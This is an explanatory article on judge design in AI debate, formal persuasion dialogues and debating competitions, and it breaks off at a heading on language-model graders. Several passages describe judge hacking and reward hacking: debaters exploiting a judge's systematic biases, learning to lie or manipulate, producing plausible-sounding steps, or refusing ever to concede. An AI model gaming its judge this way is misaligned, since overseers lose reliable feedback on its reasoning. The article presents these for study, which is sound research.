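# How adjudicators score adversarial dialogues: judge design in AI debate and persuasion games

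## What does a judge do in an adversarial dialogue?

An adversarial dialogue is an exchange in which two parties argue for opposed conclusions and a neutral third party, the judge, decides between them. Civil trials and debating competitions follow this pattern. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also studied it as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. In all these settings, the two parties are the debaters, each contribution they make is a turn, and the judge's final decision is the verdict. The judge, also called an adjudicator, can be a person or an AI model.

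*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who judges a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the traveller would choose it if the debate ended there. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each of these replies reverses the traveller's preference, because the traveller had forgotten about the passport and did not know about the expedited service.

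A phone call would settle the passport question, but other disputes leave the judge much more dependent on the debaters. Irving and colleagues also describe a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake, and Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge has to pick a winner without knowing what most of the words in either statement mean.

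### Four tasks that can come apart

A judge in an adversarial dialogue does at least four things: enforce the rules of the exchange, keep track of who is ahead, estimate what to believe, and give the verdict. These tasks can lead to different answers about the same debate.

A judge enforces the rules of the dialogue, so a party can be right and still lose because it broke one. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) works through an invented civil case in which a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant pleads insanity at the time of signing and produces a court document as proof. The plaintiff replies with a lab report showing that the document is forged. The judge refuses to admit the report because it arrived after the written phase had closed, and the plaintiff loses. That ruling has no bearing on whether the document is genuine. In Prakken's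 formal reconstruction, the arguments favour the plaintiff if the report is admitted and the defendant if it is not.

The side that is ahead can also be wrong. Bob leads as soon as he says "Bali", and if the passport cannot come in time, he is leading with a bad answer. The lead can change without much argument. Prakken defines a "current winner" for every stage of a dialogue, and in his model a plaintiff who has made a bare claim is the current winner until the defendant asks "why?". The defendant then leads without having given any reason to think that the debt does not exist.

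To decide what to believe, a judge estimates each statement's credibility, which is how likely it is to be true given who made it and what the speaker stood to gain. Alice benefits if the traveller believes her about the passport, which is a reason to doubt her. But Bob would benefit from exposing a falsehood, and he doesn't deny that the ordinary passport will be late. He only says there is a way round the problem. A sensible judge therefore becomes more confident that Alice's remark was true, even as Bob's reply puts her behind.

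Finally, the judge has to give a verdict, even if the evidence doesn't settle the question. Courts handle this with a burden of persuasion, a rule that fixes in advance which party loses an issue when the evidence on it is balanced. Criminal courts require stronger proof to convict, so a juror who thinks the accused is probably guilty can still properly vote to acquit. A verdict is the result of applying a decision rule to the judge's belief, so it sometimes differs from what the judge thinks is most likely true.

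### The judge as decision-maker and the judge as reward

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how the verdict is used. When the judge is a decision-maker, like the traveller who wants a good holiday or the civil court trying to settle a debt correctly, a mistake results in one bad decision. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) model this situation in *Debates and Decisions*. They treat a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to extract information from two informed debaters, and they look for the rules that minimise the number of cases in which the listener decides wrongly.

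In AI debate, the verdict usually also serves as a training signal for the debaters. The training method is reinforcement learning, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines as learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise the expected total of future rewards. The system tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) based on how well they turned out, and adjusts itself so that high-reward actions become more common. When the judge supplies the reward, the debater learns to win the verdict. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, the trained system can state its answer without holding a debate, so any benefit from the judge comes through its effect on training.

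When a judge's verdicts are used to train debaters, the pattern of its errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a judge gets one debate in ten wrong. If the errors are random, a debater cannot exploit them, and over many debates they only add noise to the training signal. Suppose instead that every error favors a side that should have lost but quoted precise-looking statistics. Someone who uses the verdicts only to make decisions still gets one wrong verdict in ten, as long as debaters quote such statistics about as often as before. But training rewards the debater for quoting them, so it quotes them more often, and the error rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

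Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It is the central worry about using verdicts as rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies it where the judge is an AI model weaker than the system in training.

Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one also do different damage in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the first teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward the system had earned. Someone training a model therefore often has reason to prefer the second mistake, though someone using the judge only to make a decision may have no reason to prefer either.

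The two roles overlap somewhat. Lawyers learn over the years what persuades a particular court, so even an ordinary court trains its debaters to some extent. Economists tend to assume that debaters already have the skill that training produces gradually. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the debaters know the listener's rule and play as well as they can against it, so a rule that performs well there does so even against debaters who know its weak points. However, these debaters can withhold evidence but cannot invent it, which makes the listener's task much easier than an AI judge's.

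### Three traditions

Philosophers and logicians have studied adversarial dialogue through formal dialogue games, which treat a conversation as a series of moves under explicit rules. They focus mainly on persuasion dialogues. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) defines these as dialogues where participants aim to resolve a difference of opinion and each tries to persuade the others to accept a point of view. A protocol specifies which moves are legal at each point. Effect rules specify how a move changes the commitment store, the public record of what each party has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Outcome rules determine who has won. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) applies this framework to language models.

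The classic model of adversarial dialogue has no judge. The disputants control the outcome themselves, and nobody can force a party to admit defeat. Prakken added a neutral adjudicator because the parties in a trial have to persuade the court, not each other. Earlier models of legal argument that included a judge gave it only small tasks, such as managing turns or declaring claims true or false. Prakken's adjudicator rules on whether moves are admissible, decides which side must produce evidence on a disputed point, closes the argument, and then assesses the arguments in a separate decision phase. This tradition is more useful for specifying rules and determining who is ahead than for estimating how likely a disputed premise is to be true.

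Economist Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes persuasion games as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. A seller can do this without lying, by showing a favorable test result and withholding an unfavorable one, so the buyer has to work out what the seller's silence means. More generally, a persuasion game has informed parties who choose what to reveal and a decision-maker whose choice they want to influence.

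Whether adding a rival seller helps depends largely on the decision-maker, particularly on how well informed and strategically sophisticated he or she is. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which formally tested the belief that competition brings out more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace that belief to a long tradition of legal and political thought, and note that it has been used to justify both press freedom and adversarial courts.

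Glazer and Rubinstein brought debate proper into this literature. In their model, five equally weighted considerations bear on a choice, and the right choice is the one that most of them support. The debaters know all five, but the listener knows none and has time to hear only two arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein separate the procedural rules, which govern who may speak when and what sort of argument is allowed, from the persuasion rule, which determines what the listener will conclude from each possible set of arguments. This distinction is useful well outside economics because a designer can change how a judge draws conclusions without changing the order of speeches, or vice versa.

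In AI safety, a debate is a game in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers before a judge who may know less than they do. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and the two probabilities add up to one, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A debater that spots a flaw in its opponent's case therefore has a strong incentive to point it out. AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. To keep the two apart, Elasky and colleagues call the kind with a judge "judge-mediated debate".

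Debate games are meant to help people supervise work they may not understand. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human and AI debaters, asks how anyone can give useful feedback on a long report about public policy or experimental science without understanding the science. A judge in that position is a weak judge, one less capable or less informed than the debaters. Experimenters can create this condition by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters have read, or by using a smaller AI model as the judge. Studying only strong judges would be pointless, since a judge who could answer the question unaided would have little need of a debate.

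Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opposition itself helps. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Some researchers assign the adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the adviser defend its own answer, arguing that forcing it to defend one it would not endorse makes consultancy look worse than it is.

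In much of this work, the judge is a language model that reads the exchange and returns a winner, or a probability that one side is right. Researchers use models mainly because training takes far more debates than people have time to read. Irving and colleagues already expected that models trained to predict human judgments would have to judge most debates. They thought these models could be weaker than the debaters because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

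Michael's audience objected that rewarding a system for winning will teach it to lie and manipulate. Michael replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point this out, and that the judge can also enforce norms, for instance by accepting arguments only from debaters who keep to agreed rules of engagement. Enforcing rules is the oldest of the judge's tasks, and here it is partly a way to protect the verdict from debaters who have learned to win by lying and manipulating.

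### Why anyone would score a single turn

In addition to a verdict, many designs ask the judge for turn scores, which are numbers given to individual turns, mainly because a verdict gives so little feedback. A debater that loses after ten turns can't tell from the verdict where it went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information over many steps, explains that a reward given only at the end typically assigns too much credit to the last step or too little to the decisive earlier one. If Alice's passport objection wins her the debate on turn three and the two sides then trade remarks about beaches for another six turns, training on the verdict alone reinforces the beach remarks along with the objection.

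The same gap appears in dialogues with no opponent. In *EIBench* (2026), a model tries to calm an upset person played by a simulator. Some replies in a conversation can help while others make matters worse, and the final reward doesn't distinguish between them. *EIBench* therefore has the simulator update the person's emotional state after each reply and bases the reward on the change.

Turn-by-turn records also help people inspect the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues argue in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that debate is no more reliable than the adjudication that turns it into a training signal. They want datasets to keep the full ordered transcript, with speakers and stages marked, so researchers can model how a judge's beliefs shift during the debate. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge's beliefs shifted when the evidence appeared or when one of the speakers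 started to sound confident.

Designers must choose which unit of a dialogue the judge scores. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the adjudicator, a language model, scores each challenge together with its rebuttal and finds the challenge valid, the rebuttal valid, or the matter unresolved. Scoring the two together makes sense because the worth of a challenge often depends on whether the other side can answer it. The designers also bar the adjudicator from making arguments, holding a belief of its own, or seeing the arguers' personas, so that it assesses the arguments rather than who made them.

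An intermediate score can become the goal in itself. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces. Captures usually help, but a program rewarded for them can become over-aggressive and lose. The same problem can occur when a system is rewarded for individual reasoning steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process reward models, which estimate the probability *q* that a given step in a solution is correct and can give the system a reward of log *q*. This reward is close to zero for a step the model rates as almost certainly right, and heavily negative for one it rates as wrong. If the estimate tracks plausibility instead of validity, the system learns to produce steps that read well, and its answers can get less reliable while its scores improve.

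Debate also complicates scoring because the value of a turn may not be clear until later. Suppose the judge rewarded each debater for the lead it held at the end of its own turn. Bob would be rewarded for "Bali" even if the passport objection refuted it in the next turn, and he would learn that an answer only needs to survive until his opponent speaks. Now suppose Alice had opened the exchange about passports by asking Bob which week he planned to travel. The question would seem pointless and get no reward, but it would win her the debate two turns later, once Bob had committed to a date the expedited service could not meet.

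## How do formal persuasion dialogues decide which moves are legal and who is winning?

The rules of a formal persuasion dialogue define a few types of move and specify which moves can answer which. The pattern of replies then determines exactly who is ahead at any point, without anyone having to judge how convincing a speech was.

The approach goes back to the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, who wanted to explain what is wrong with fallacies. According to notes on his 1970 book *Fallacies* from McMaster University, formal logic could explain what is wrong with arguments that have an invalid form, but not with begging the question, which need not involve any invalid step. Hamblin treated such fallacies as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. He proposed a new discipline, formal dialectic, to study dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’*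 (2010) quotes his definition of a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues".

Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes a system Hamblin built as an example. Two participants, White and Black, speak in turn, and each has a commitment store. A speaker becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing to it, or by accepting other statements from which it clearly follows. If one party asks "Why A?", the other must assert A, disown it, or offer some statement B together with "if B, then A". Walton notes that the usual burden of proof requires whoever makes a claim to support it when challenged, whereas here a party can just repeat it. Either party can also demand that the other resolve a contradiction in its store, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues.

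Prakken's 2006 review describes how later designers used these ideas. In a 1979 system by the philosopher Jim Mackenzie, silence implies consent, so a claim enters both the speaker's and the hearer's stores and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges it. Mackenzie did not define a winner, and his rules let the parties trade unrelated claims. In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe separated assertions, which a party must defend, from concessions, which it need not. Their players must also answer every challenge and argument from the previous turn, which keeps the dialogue on its subject but prevents them from postponing a reply or returning to an earlier point.

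### Moves and permitted replies

Six moves recur across these systems. A debater can claim a statement X, ask why X, argue X since Y, concede X, retract X, or question whether the other side holds X. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sorts the replies to these moves into attacks, which continue the dispute, and surrenders, which end that line of dispute. The table combines this scheme with each move's usual effect on the speaker's commitment store. Prakken's system has no "question" move, so the table lists only the usual answers to that move.

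| Move | Effect on speaker's store | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim X | adds X | why X | concede X |
| why X | none | X since Y | retract X |
| X since Y | adds X and Y | why Y; a counterargument | concede Y; concede X |
| concede X | adds X | none | none |
| retract X | removes X | none | none |
| question X | none | (answers: claim X, claim not-X, retract X) | |

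A counterargument can support the opposite conclusion, deny a premise, or accept the premises but deny that they support the conclusion. Logicians call the last kind an undercutter.

Every move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other side, with a type of reply that the table permits. A debater can't give the same reply to the same move twice, or attack a point after surrendering on it. But the reply doesn't have to be to the latest move. In Prakken's most flexible protocol, debaters can go back to an earlier point, try a second argument where the first failed, or put off an answer indefinitely.

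The store records public positions, which may differ from beliefs. A defendant who knows he is guilty can still be committed to his innocence. The stores also show what the two sides no longer dispute. In the running example in Prakken's review, Paul says his car is safe and Olga disagrees. By the time Paul gives up, both stores contain the statements that the car has an airbag and that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. A judge could treat both statements as settled between the parties, though not necessarily as true.

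### Computing the current winner

Traditionally, the proponent of a claim wins when the opponent concedes it, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. Prakken saw that a player could avoid losing under this rule by refusing to give in and arguing until the other side got tired. His 2005 system therefore identifies a current winner at every stage, whether or not anyone has given in.

The method labels each claim, challenge and argument "in" or "out". A move is in if it has no attacks or if every attack on it is out, and it is out if at least one attack on it is in. The exception is a move that the other side has surrendered to, which is in regardless of any attacks. Labelling starts with the moves that have no replies and works back to the opening claim, and every finite dialogue has exactly one labelling. The proponent is winning if the opening claim is in; otherwise, the opponent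 is winning.

Paul and Olga's argument contains six moves that matter for the labels:

1. Paul claims that his car is safe.
2. Olga asks why it is safe, attacking move 1.
3. Paul says it is safe since it has an airbag, attacking move 2.
4. Olga says it is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. This attacks move 3.
5. Paul says the reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. This attacks move 4.
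6. Olga says the car is still not safe, since its top speed is very high. This attacks move 3 again.

During the dialogue, Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, and Paul concedes that the newspapers ran the story. A player can concede a premise without conceding the argument that uses it, so neither concession affects the labels.

| After move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Current winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
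| 1 | in | | | | | | Paul |
| 2 | out | in | | | | | Olga |
| 3 | in | out | in | | | | Paul |
| 4 | out | in | out | in | | | Olga |
| 5 | in | out | in | out | in | | Paul |
| 6 | out | in | out | out | in | in | Olga |

Olga never answers Paul's point about newspapers, so move 5 stays in and move 4 stays out. But her new argument about speed is enough to put move 3 out. Her original "why?" then has no successful answer, so Paul's opening claim is out and he is losing the debate, even though his point about newspapers stands.

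Paul can recover by attacking the argument about speed, or by going back to move 2 and giving another reason why the car is safe. He gains nothing by finding a second fault with the newspaper story, because move 4 is already labelled out. Prakken's rule of relevance makes that reply illegal, because an attack must change the label of the opening claim. Another rule gives the turn to whoever is currently losing. The loser may make some relevant concessions first, but has to finish with a move that takes the lead, and then the turn passes to the other side.

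These two rules keep a debate focused, but they also make the labels less useful for scoring. If every completed turn must change who is winning, every completed turn gets the same fixed reward for taking the lead. The labels show whether a move affected the result, but turning them into a graded score requires further choices.

Prakken also offers a looser version for settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers can't answer each other immediately. In this version, an attack only has to give the speaker a new way to win or remove one of the opponent's ways to win. Olga could then make her arguments about newspapers and speed in a single turn, and Paul would have to defeat both to regain the lead.

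The relevance rule can clash with another common rule, which requires each debater's own commitments to be consistent. Prakken gives an abstract example, restated here with a car. Suppose Paul says his car is safe because it protects its passengers in a crash and has passed its inspection. Olga asks why it protects them, and he says it has an airbag. When she asks why he thinks it has one, he gives a different reason for the protection, which is that the car has a reinforced frame. Olga then argues that the car can't have passed its inspection, since it has no airbag.

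Paul has a good answer, which is that a car without an airbag can still pass if it has a reinforced frame. But this answer uses Olga's premise that the car has no airbag, and his commitment store still contains the claim that it has one, so the consistency rule forbids the answer. Retracting that claim would remove the inconsistency, but the relevance rule forbids the retraction because it would not affect who is winning. Paul therefore loses a debate that he should win based on the undefeated arguments. A judge who automatically penalises every contradiction can make the same mistake.

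Mackenzie's alternative was to leave the contradiction legal and let the opponent demand that the speaker resolve it. Prakken sketches a similar move that lets a debater answer a challenge by pointing out that the challenger has already said the same thing. Under either approach, a debater who drops a bad argument has a chance to correct the record before losing because of it.

### What the labels leave out

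The labels can be assigned without judging persuasiveness, but they are only as good as the moves the debaters make. Prakken proved that the current winner closely matches the underlying logic if nobody has surrendered anything and the debaters have made every relevant counterargument that the statements on the record allow. The proponent is then winning exactly when the premises that remain defended support an argument for the main claim that survives all counterarguments.

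The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose two of the proponent's arguments together supply the premises for an objection to the first of them, and the opponent doesn't notice. The opening claim stays in, even though the statements on the record no longer justify it. A debater can also lose a good case by making an unnecessary concession.

Relevance in this sense depends on a move's position in the tree, so a nonsensical argument can still be relevant. Prakken's example is the argument that you owe someone 50,000 dollars since the earth is round. If it answers an open challenge, it counts as relevant and stands until the other side attacks it.

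The reply tree also does not easily accommodate cross-examination. A prosecutor might ask a suspect's alibi witness whether she is a student, and then whether the day in question fell in the summer holiday. The purpose of these questions becomes clear only when the prosecutor asks whether all students are away in the summer. Prakken acknowledges that his system excludes such sequences because each move must identify its target. Alice's innocent-looking question about Bob's travel dates would have the same problem.

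The rules also make it too easy to keep asking "why?" A challenge adds nothing to the challenger's store, so the challenger has nothing new to defend, and it puts the challenger ahead until the other side answers. The answer contains a new premise, which the challenger can challenge in turn. Prakken calls this filibustering. A debater who does it is winning whenever the dialogue stops after a challenge. The current-winner rule therefore discourages debaters from ignoring objections but doesn't stop them from objecting to everything.

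Prakken mentions two remedies. The dialogue can start from facts that neither side may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger of a statement has to argue against it.

### Adding an adjudicator

The third party has a much larger role in Prakken's 2008 model of adjudication dialogues. Each debater ends a turn by passing, and the adjudicator can then make rulings before the next debater speaks. However, the adjudicator can't put forward arguments until the argument phase is over.

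A ruling enters the tree as an attack that nobody may answer, so it stays in and the move it attacks stays out. In the case of the 500-euro contract, the ruling defeats the late lab report. The court document therefore survives, as does the defence of insanity that depends on it, and the effect carries up the tree to the plaintiff's claim. The system needs no special rule for how an inadmissible document affects the result.

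The burden of production, the duty to offer evidence on a disputed point, normally falls on whoever made the statement. A debater challenged with "why X?" can try to shift it by replying "why not X?", and unless that reply is illegal, the adjudicator then decides who bears the burden. In the contract case, the defendant disputes his signature and the plaintiff asks him why. The adjudicator makes the plaintiff prove the signature genuine, and the plaintiff produces three known signatures that resemble it. The court document looks official, so the burden instead falls on the party disputing it, and the plaintiff has to prove that it is not genuine.

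This second ruling shows how an adjudicator can stop a filibuster. Challenging the document no longer puts the plaintiff ahead, and he stays behind until he produces an argument of his own. Walton uses a dispute over a stolen rake to show the kind of tactic that makes such rulings necessary. Alfred has accused Bob of the theft, and his opponent Dana points out that Alfred's witness has lied before. Instead of defending the witness, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob is innocent. The tactic backfires because Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale, but it would often let the accuser avoid an awkward reply.

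After the argument phase, only the adjudicator can move. Prakken's adjudicator can attack a premise, deny that an argument supports its conclusion, or rank one argument above another that conflicts with it. Any argument it does not challenge counts as accepted. In the contract case, the adjudicator ranks the plaintiff's evidence about the signature above the defendant's. But the plaintiff also argued that he could not have known about the defendant's insanity, since the defendant looked normal. The adjudicator rejects this because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, and the plaintiff loses.

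In the formal version of the case, the adjudicator prefers the plaintiff's signature evidence simply because he or she found it convincing. The model still relies on the adjudicator's opinion here and doesn't help form it, but it records where that opinion entered and which results depended on it. However, if the defendant concedes the main claim, or the plaintiff retracts it, the adjudicator can only close the dispute.

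### Estimating what the listener believes

An argument can win under the rules without persuading the listener. The computer scientist Anthony Hunter and his collaborators have built systems that try to predict what the listener believes. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, give the example of an adviser who wants a student to join a programme to stop smoking. The student may fear losing weight from anxiety or gaining it from snacking. The adviser has to guess which argument the student believes before choosing a reply.

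The system built by Hadoux and colleagues estimates how strongly a person believes each argument and which concerns matter to that person. It updates its belief estimates during the dialogue and chooses its next move using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. With human participants, it was more persuasive than a baseline that ignored beliefs and concerns. The researchers deliberately avoided rules for which arguments ought to win, citing studies in which such rules predicted people's behaviour poorly. Such rules assign the in and out labels, which show who should be ahead given the replies but may be a poor guide to what a particular judge now thinks.

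### Language models under formal rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, by Jordan Robinson and colleagues, compares formal winning with perceived persuasiveness. The researchers built a platform called PERSUASIO that applies the moves and commitment rules from Prakken's 2006 review to debates in ordinary English. They ran 192 debates on it: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. All were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Each turn was limited to five sentences.

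The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine model configurations, three each for GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The basic version of each model wrote its replies directly. The second used several agents to draft candidate sentences and pick the most persuasive. The third did the same but also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments.

The platform decided each debate by its own formal rules. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers then ranked the debaters from each set of results with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each debater's strength from pairwise wins and losses.

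The crowd ranked all nine model configurations above all 13 humans. Under formal adjudication, a student whom the crowd had ranked fifteenth came first, and the crowd's favourite, GPT-4o with agents and retrieval, came thirteenth. Adding agents and retrieval generally made the models more persuasive to readers but didn't reliably help them win.

The paper describes a sharp fall for the models in the formal ranking and says that humans took six of the top ten places, but the ranking itself lists five. Humans also took all of the bottom eight places, and the average formal rank was 8 for the models and about 14 for the students. The formal ranking narrowed the models' lead, and the best students were competitive with them, but the models still did better on average.

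Agreement among the crowd raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188 (0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, most demographic groups produced nearly the same overall ranking. Some of the difference between the crowd's ranking and the formal one may arise because the raters saw only four turns at a time, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

Other limits affect how far the result generalises. The human debaters were students, some of whom said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those available in late 2026. Mistral's basic version came second in the formal ranking without ever debating a human. The researchers ran no significance tests, so differences between neighbouring ranks may be due to chance.

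### Can a debater who never yields lose?

The most serious problem with PERSUASIO's formal ranking is its win condition. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* uses commitment stores but not the in and out labels. A debater wins only if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts its own. Each model also determines whether its own move counts as a concession or retraction. If neither debater concedes or retracts within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes if a human is taking part, the debate is a draw.

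A debater who never yields therefore cannot lose. The ranking counts a draw as half a win for each side, so this debater can ignore every objection and still get at least half a win from every debate, and a full win whenever an opponent gives way. Prakken had introduced the notion of a current winner in 2005 to deal with this behaviour.

The models' instructions gave them some encouragement to behave this way by stating the win condition. In the versions with several agents, the agent that chose the final sentences also had a list of moves ranked by persuasiveness, with conceding and retracting at the bottom. The researchers suggest that models lost ground under formal adjudication because they reason less well than they write. That may be right, but a model would also lose ground by conceding readily and gain it by refusing to concede. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in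 their willingness to concede, and the models' ranking can't separate that willingness from skill in argument.

Applying the in and out labels to the same transcripts would help, because a debater who left a successful objection unanswered would fall behind even without admitting anything. But the moves are hard to identify. PERSUASIO uses a language model to classify each sentence, and in a test on 60 sentences the candidate models were right about two times in three. They often confused "why" with "question", which matters because only "why" attacks a claim. If errors were independent, a classifier with that accuracy would label all six of Paul and Olga's moves correctly in about one in eleven exchanges. A single mistake can reverse every label between the misread move and the opening claim.

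The researchers propose comparing their results with those of a separate, neutral adjudicator. Debaters could then no longer prevent their own defeat. The adjudicator would still have to read ordinary sentences and decide which were attacks, what they attacked, and whether they succeeded.

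## How are individual speeches graded in competitions and by language models?

Judges at debating competitions listen to ordinary speech without formal labels, decide which attacks succeeded, and score each speaker. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) had no single judging guide for more than three decades. Organisers compiled one for the 2015 tournament in Malaysia and overhauled it in 2021, and WUDC now publishes a version updated for the 2026 tournament in Sofia. The 2015 edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* sets out the scheme that later organisers amended.

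Under the 2015 rules, four teams of two debate a motion, with two teams on each side. Each of the eight speakers gives one seven-minute speech, so a speech is a single turn. Opponents can offer short interjections, called points of information, which the speaker may accept or refuse. A panel of judges then ranks the teams from first to fourth, with no draws. The panel has 15 minutes to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. The judges ask which team was most persuasive about what its side had to prove, within the rules.

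### The ordinary intelligent voter

WUDC asks judges to judge as an imagined "ordinary intelligent voter" to keep them from rewarding whatever they already believe. This voter reads newspapers in depth but not technical journals, has no view yet on the motion, and comes from no particular country. An economist on the panel must therefore disregard a mention of the Laffer curve if the speaker doesn't explain it. WUDC admits that few real people, perhaps none, are like this.

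WUDC doesn't let a judge credit a speech that he or she considers irrational rabble-rousing on the grounds that the ordinary voter would have fallen for it. Judges have to set aside their extra knowledge when they take that voter's perspective, but they must still reason as well as they normally would.

WUDC also does not treat style as a separate source of persuasiveness. Judges give no credit for a powerful sentence that gives no reason for the speaker's conclusion, or for a good reason that they can't follow.

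### Unanswered arguments and broken rules

Judges credit any argument that isn't wildly implausible or contradictory until somebody rebuts it. If the opening team gives a strong reason for its policy and everyone ignores it, judges must still give that reason its original weight, even if the debate has moved on.

Under Prakken's labels, an unanswered argument also stands, but the labels have no degrees, so a nonsensical argument can stand as firmly as any other. WUDC's judges can give an unanswered argument very little weight, or treat a remark as no argument at all. In WUDC's example, a speaker defends legalising drugs by saying that pink elephants are cute, and opponents lose nothing by not answering this.

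Sometimes a team has no chance to reply to a point, for instance because the last speaker of the debate explained it in a new way. The judges then have to estimate how well the point would have held up against a reply. WUDC calls this a last resort because the judges are supplying analysis that should have come from the teams.

The chair of the panel interrupts only for violations that disrupt the debate, such as speaking past eight minutes, using props, or pestering a speaker with points of information. Other violations cost a team credit or make it less persuasive:

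- Judges disregard anything a speaker says after seven minutes and fifteen seconds, but they don't deduct marks for it.
- They ignore a new argument from the final opposition speaker and impose no further penalty.
- When a team contradicts itself, they can disregard both arguments, disregard one, or treat both as weaker.
- When a speaker refuses every point of information, they become less confident that the speaker's arguments would survive an attack. They can't credit the opponents with points the opponents never made.

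The rule on contradictions is more lenient than the consistency rule under which Paul lost his debate about the airbag, because the judge can consider how much the contradiction matters. WUDC also holds that no single fault automatically puts a team last, because another team could always commit the same fault and then do something worse.

### Speaker scores

Once the panel has ranked the teams, it gives each speaker a score from 50 to 100. The average speech at the tournament should get 75, and most scores fall between the high 60s and low 80s. WUDC treats the scale as a convention and asks judges to follow it instead of their own standards, because the scores break ties between teams with equal ranking points.

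The two speakers on a higher-ranked team must together outscore the two on the team ranked below them. Judges therefore fit their scores for individual speeches to a verdict they have already reached. These scores add some information, such as which partner spoke better, but they can't serve as an independent check on the verdict.

### Rubrics and argument tracking

The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) use the same imagined voter, according to their *Judge Training* (2023), but divide the mark for each speech into 40 points for style, 40 for content and 20 for strategy. In practice, totals run from 60 to 80, so a flawless speech gets 32 for style, 32 for content and 16 for strategy, while an average one gets 28, 28 and 14. WSDC tells judges to value each speech "within its own bubble" before they consider the whole debate, so an opening speaker can keep a high mark even if the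 other side later refutes the arguments.

WSDC forbids "low point wins", in which the team with fewer points wins the debate. If a judge gives one team more points but has a better overall impression of the other, the judge has to change either the points or the overall impression.

With a rubric, debaters can see where their marks came from, and judges assess the same features of every speech. Debaters also learn exactly what earns marks. On the WSDC scale, going from average to flawless earns four points in either style or content, so a fluent speaker can make up for weak arguments, which WUDC's rules are meant to prevent. The Reagan Foundation (2026) asks its competition judges to look for stories or real-world examples and a constructive tone, so a debater who has read those instructions may include a story even if the argument doesn't need one.

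The National Space Society's *2025 spUN University Student Debate Adjudication for World Schools Debate Championship* (2025) adds a fourth category and deducts a fixed three points from a speaker who doesn't respond to two points of information when opponents have offered more than three. This deduction would lower a speech from 92, the bottom of the "excellent" band, to 89, in the "extremely good" band. The rule is easy to apply, but a speaker who expects a devastating question can choose to lose three points rather than answer it. Under WUDC's vaguer rule, speakers don't know the penalty in advance, though more is left to the judge's discretion.

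Other formats put more weight on tracking each argument. In American policy debate, many judges keep a "flow", notes in columns that follow every argument from speech to speech, and treat an argument as conceded if the other side drops it. Liu and colleagues describe formal debates in which debaters must cite evidence as they speak and be ready to produce the source excerpts, known as "cut cards". Flow judging rewards debaters for answering everything and leaves less room for the judge's taste. But it also gives them a reason to make more arguments than their opponents have time to answer, which is one reason policy debaters often speak extremely fast. WUDC tries to remove this incentive by telling judges that the number of arguments doesn't matter in itself.

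Even with complete notes, judges still have to decide which arguments matter most. WSDC suggests that judges look at how long the teams spent on each issue, what they agreed was important, and what reasons they gave for ranking one issue above another. Judges should use their own ranking only if the teams offered none. One weakness of counting time is that a team can spend most of its speeches on whichever issue it is winning.

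### Language models as speech graders

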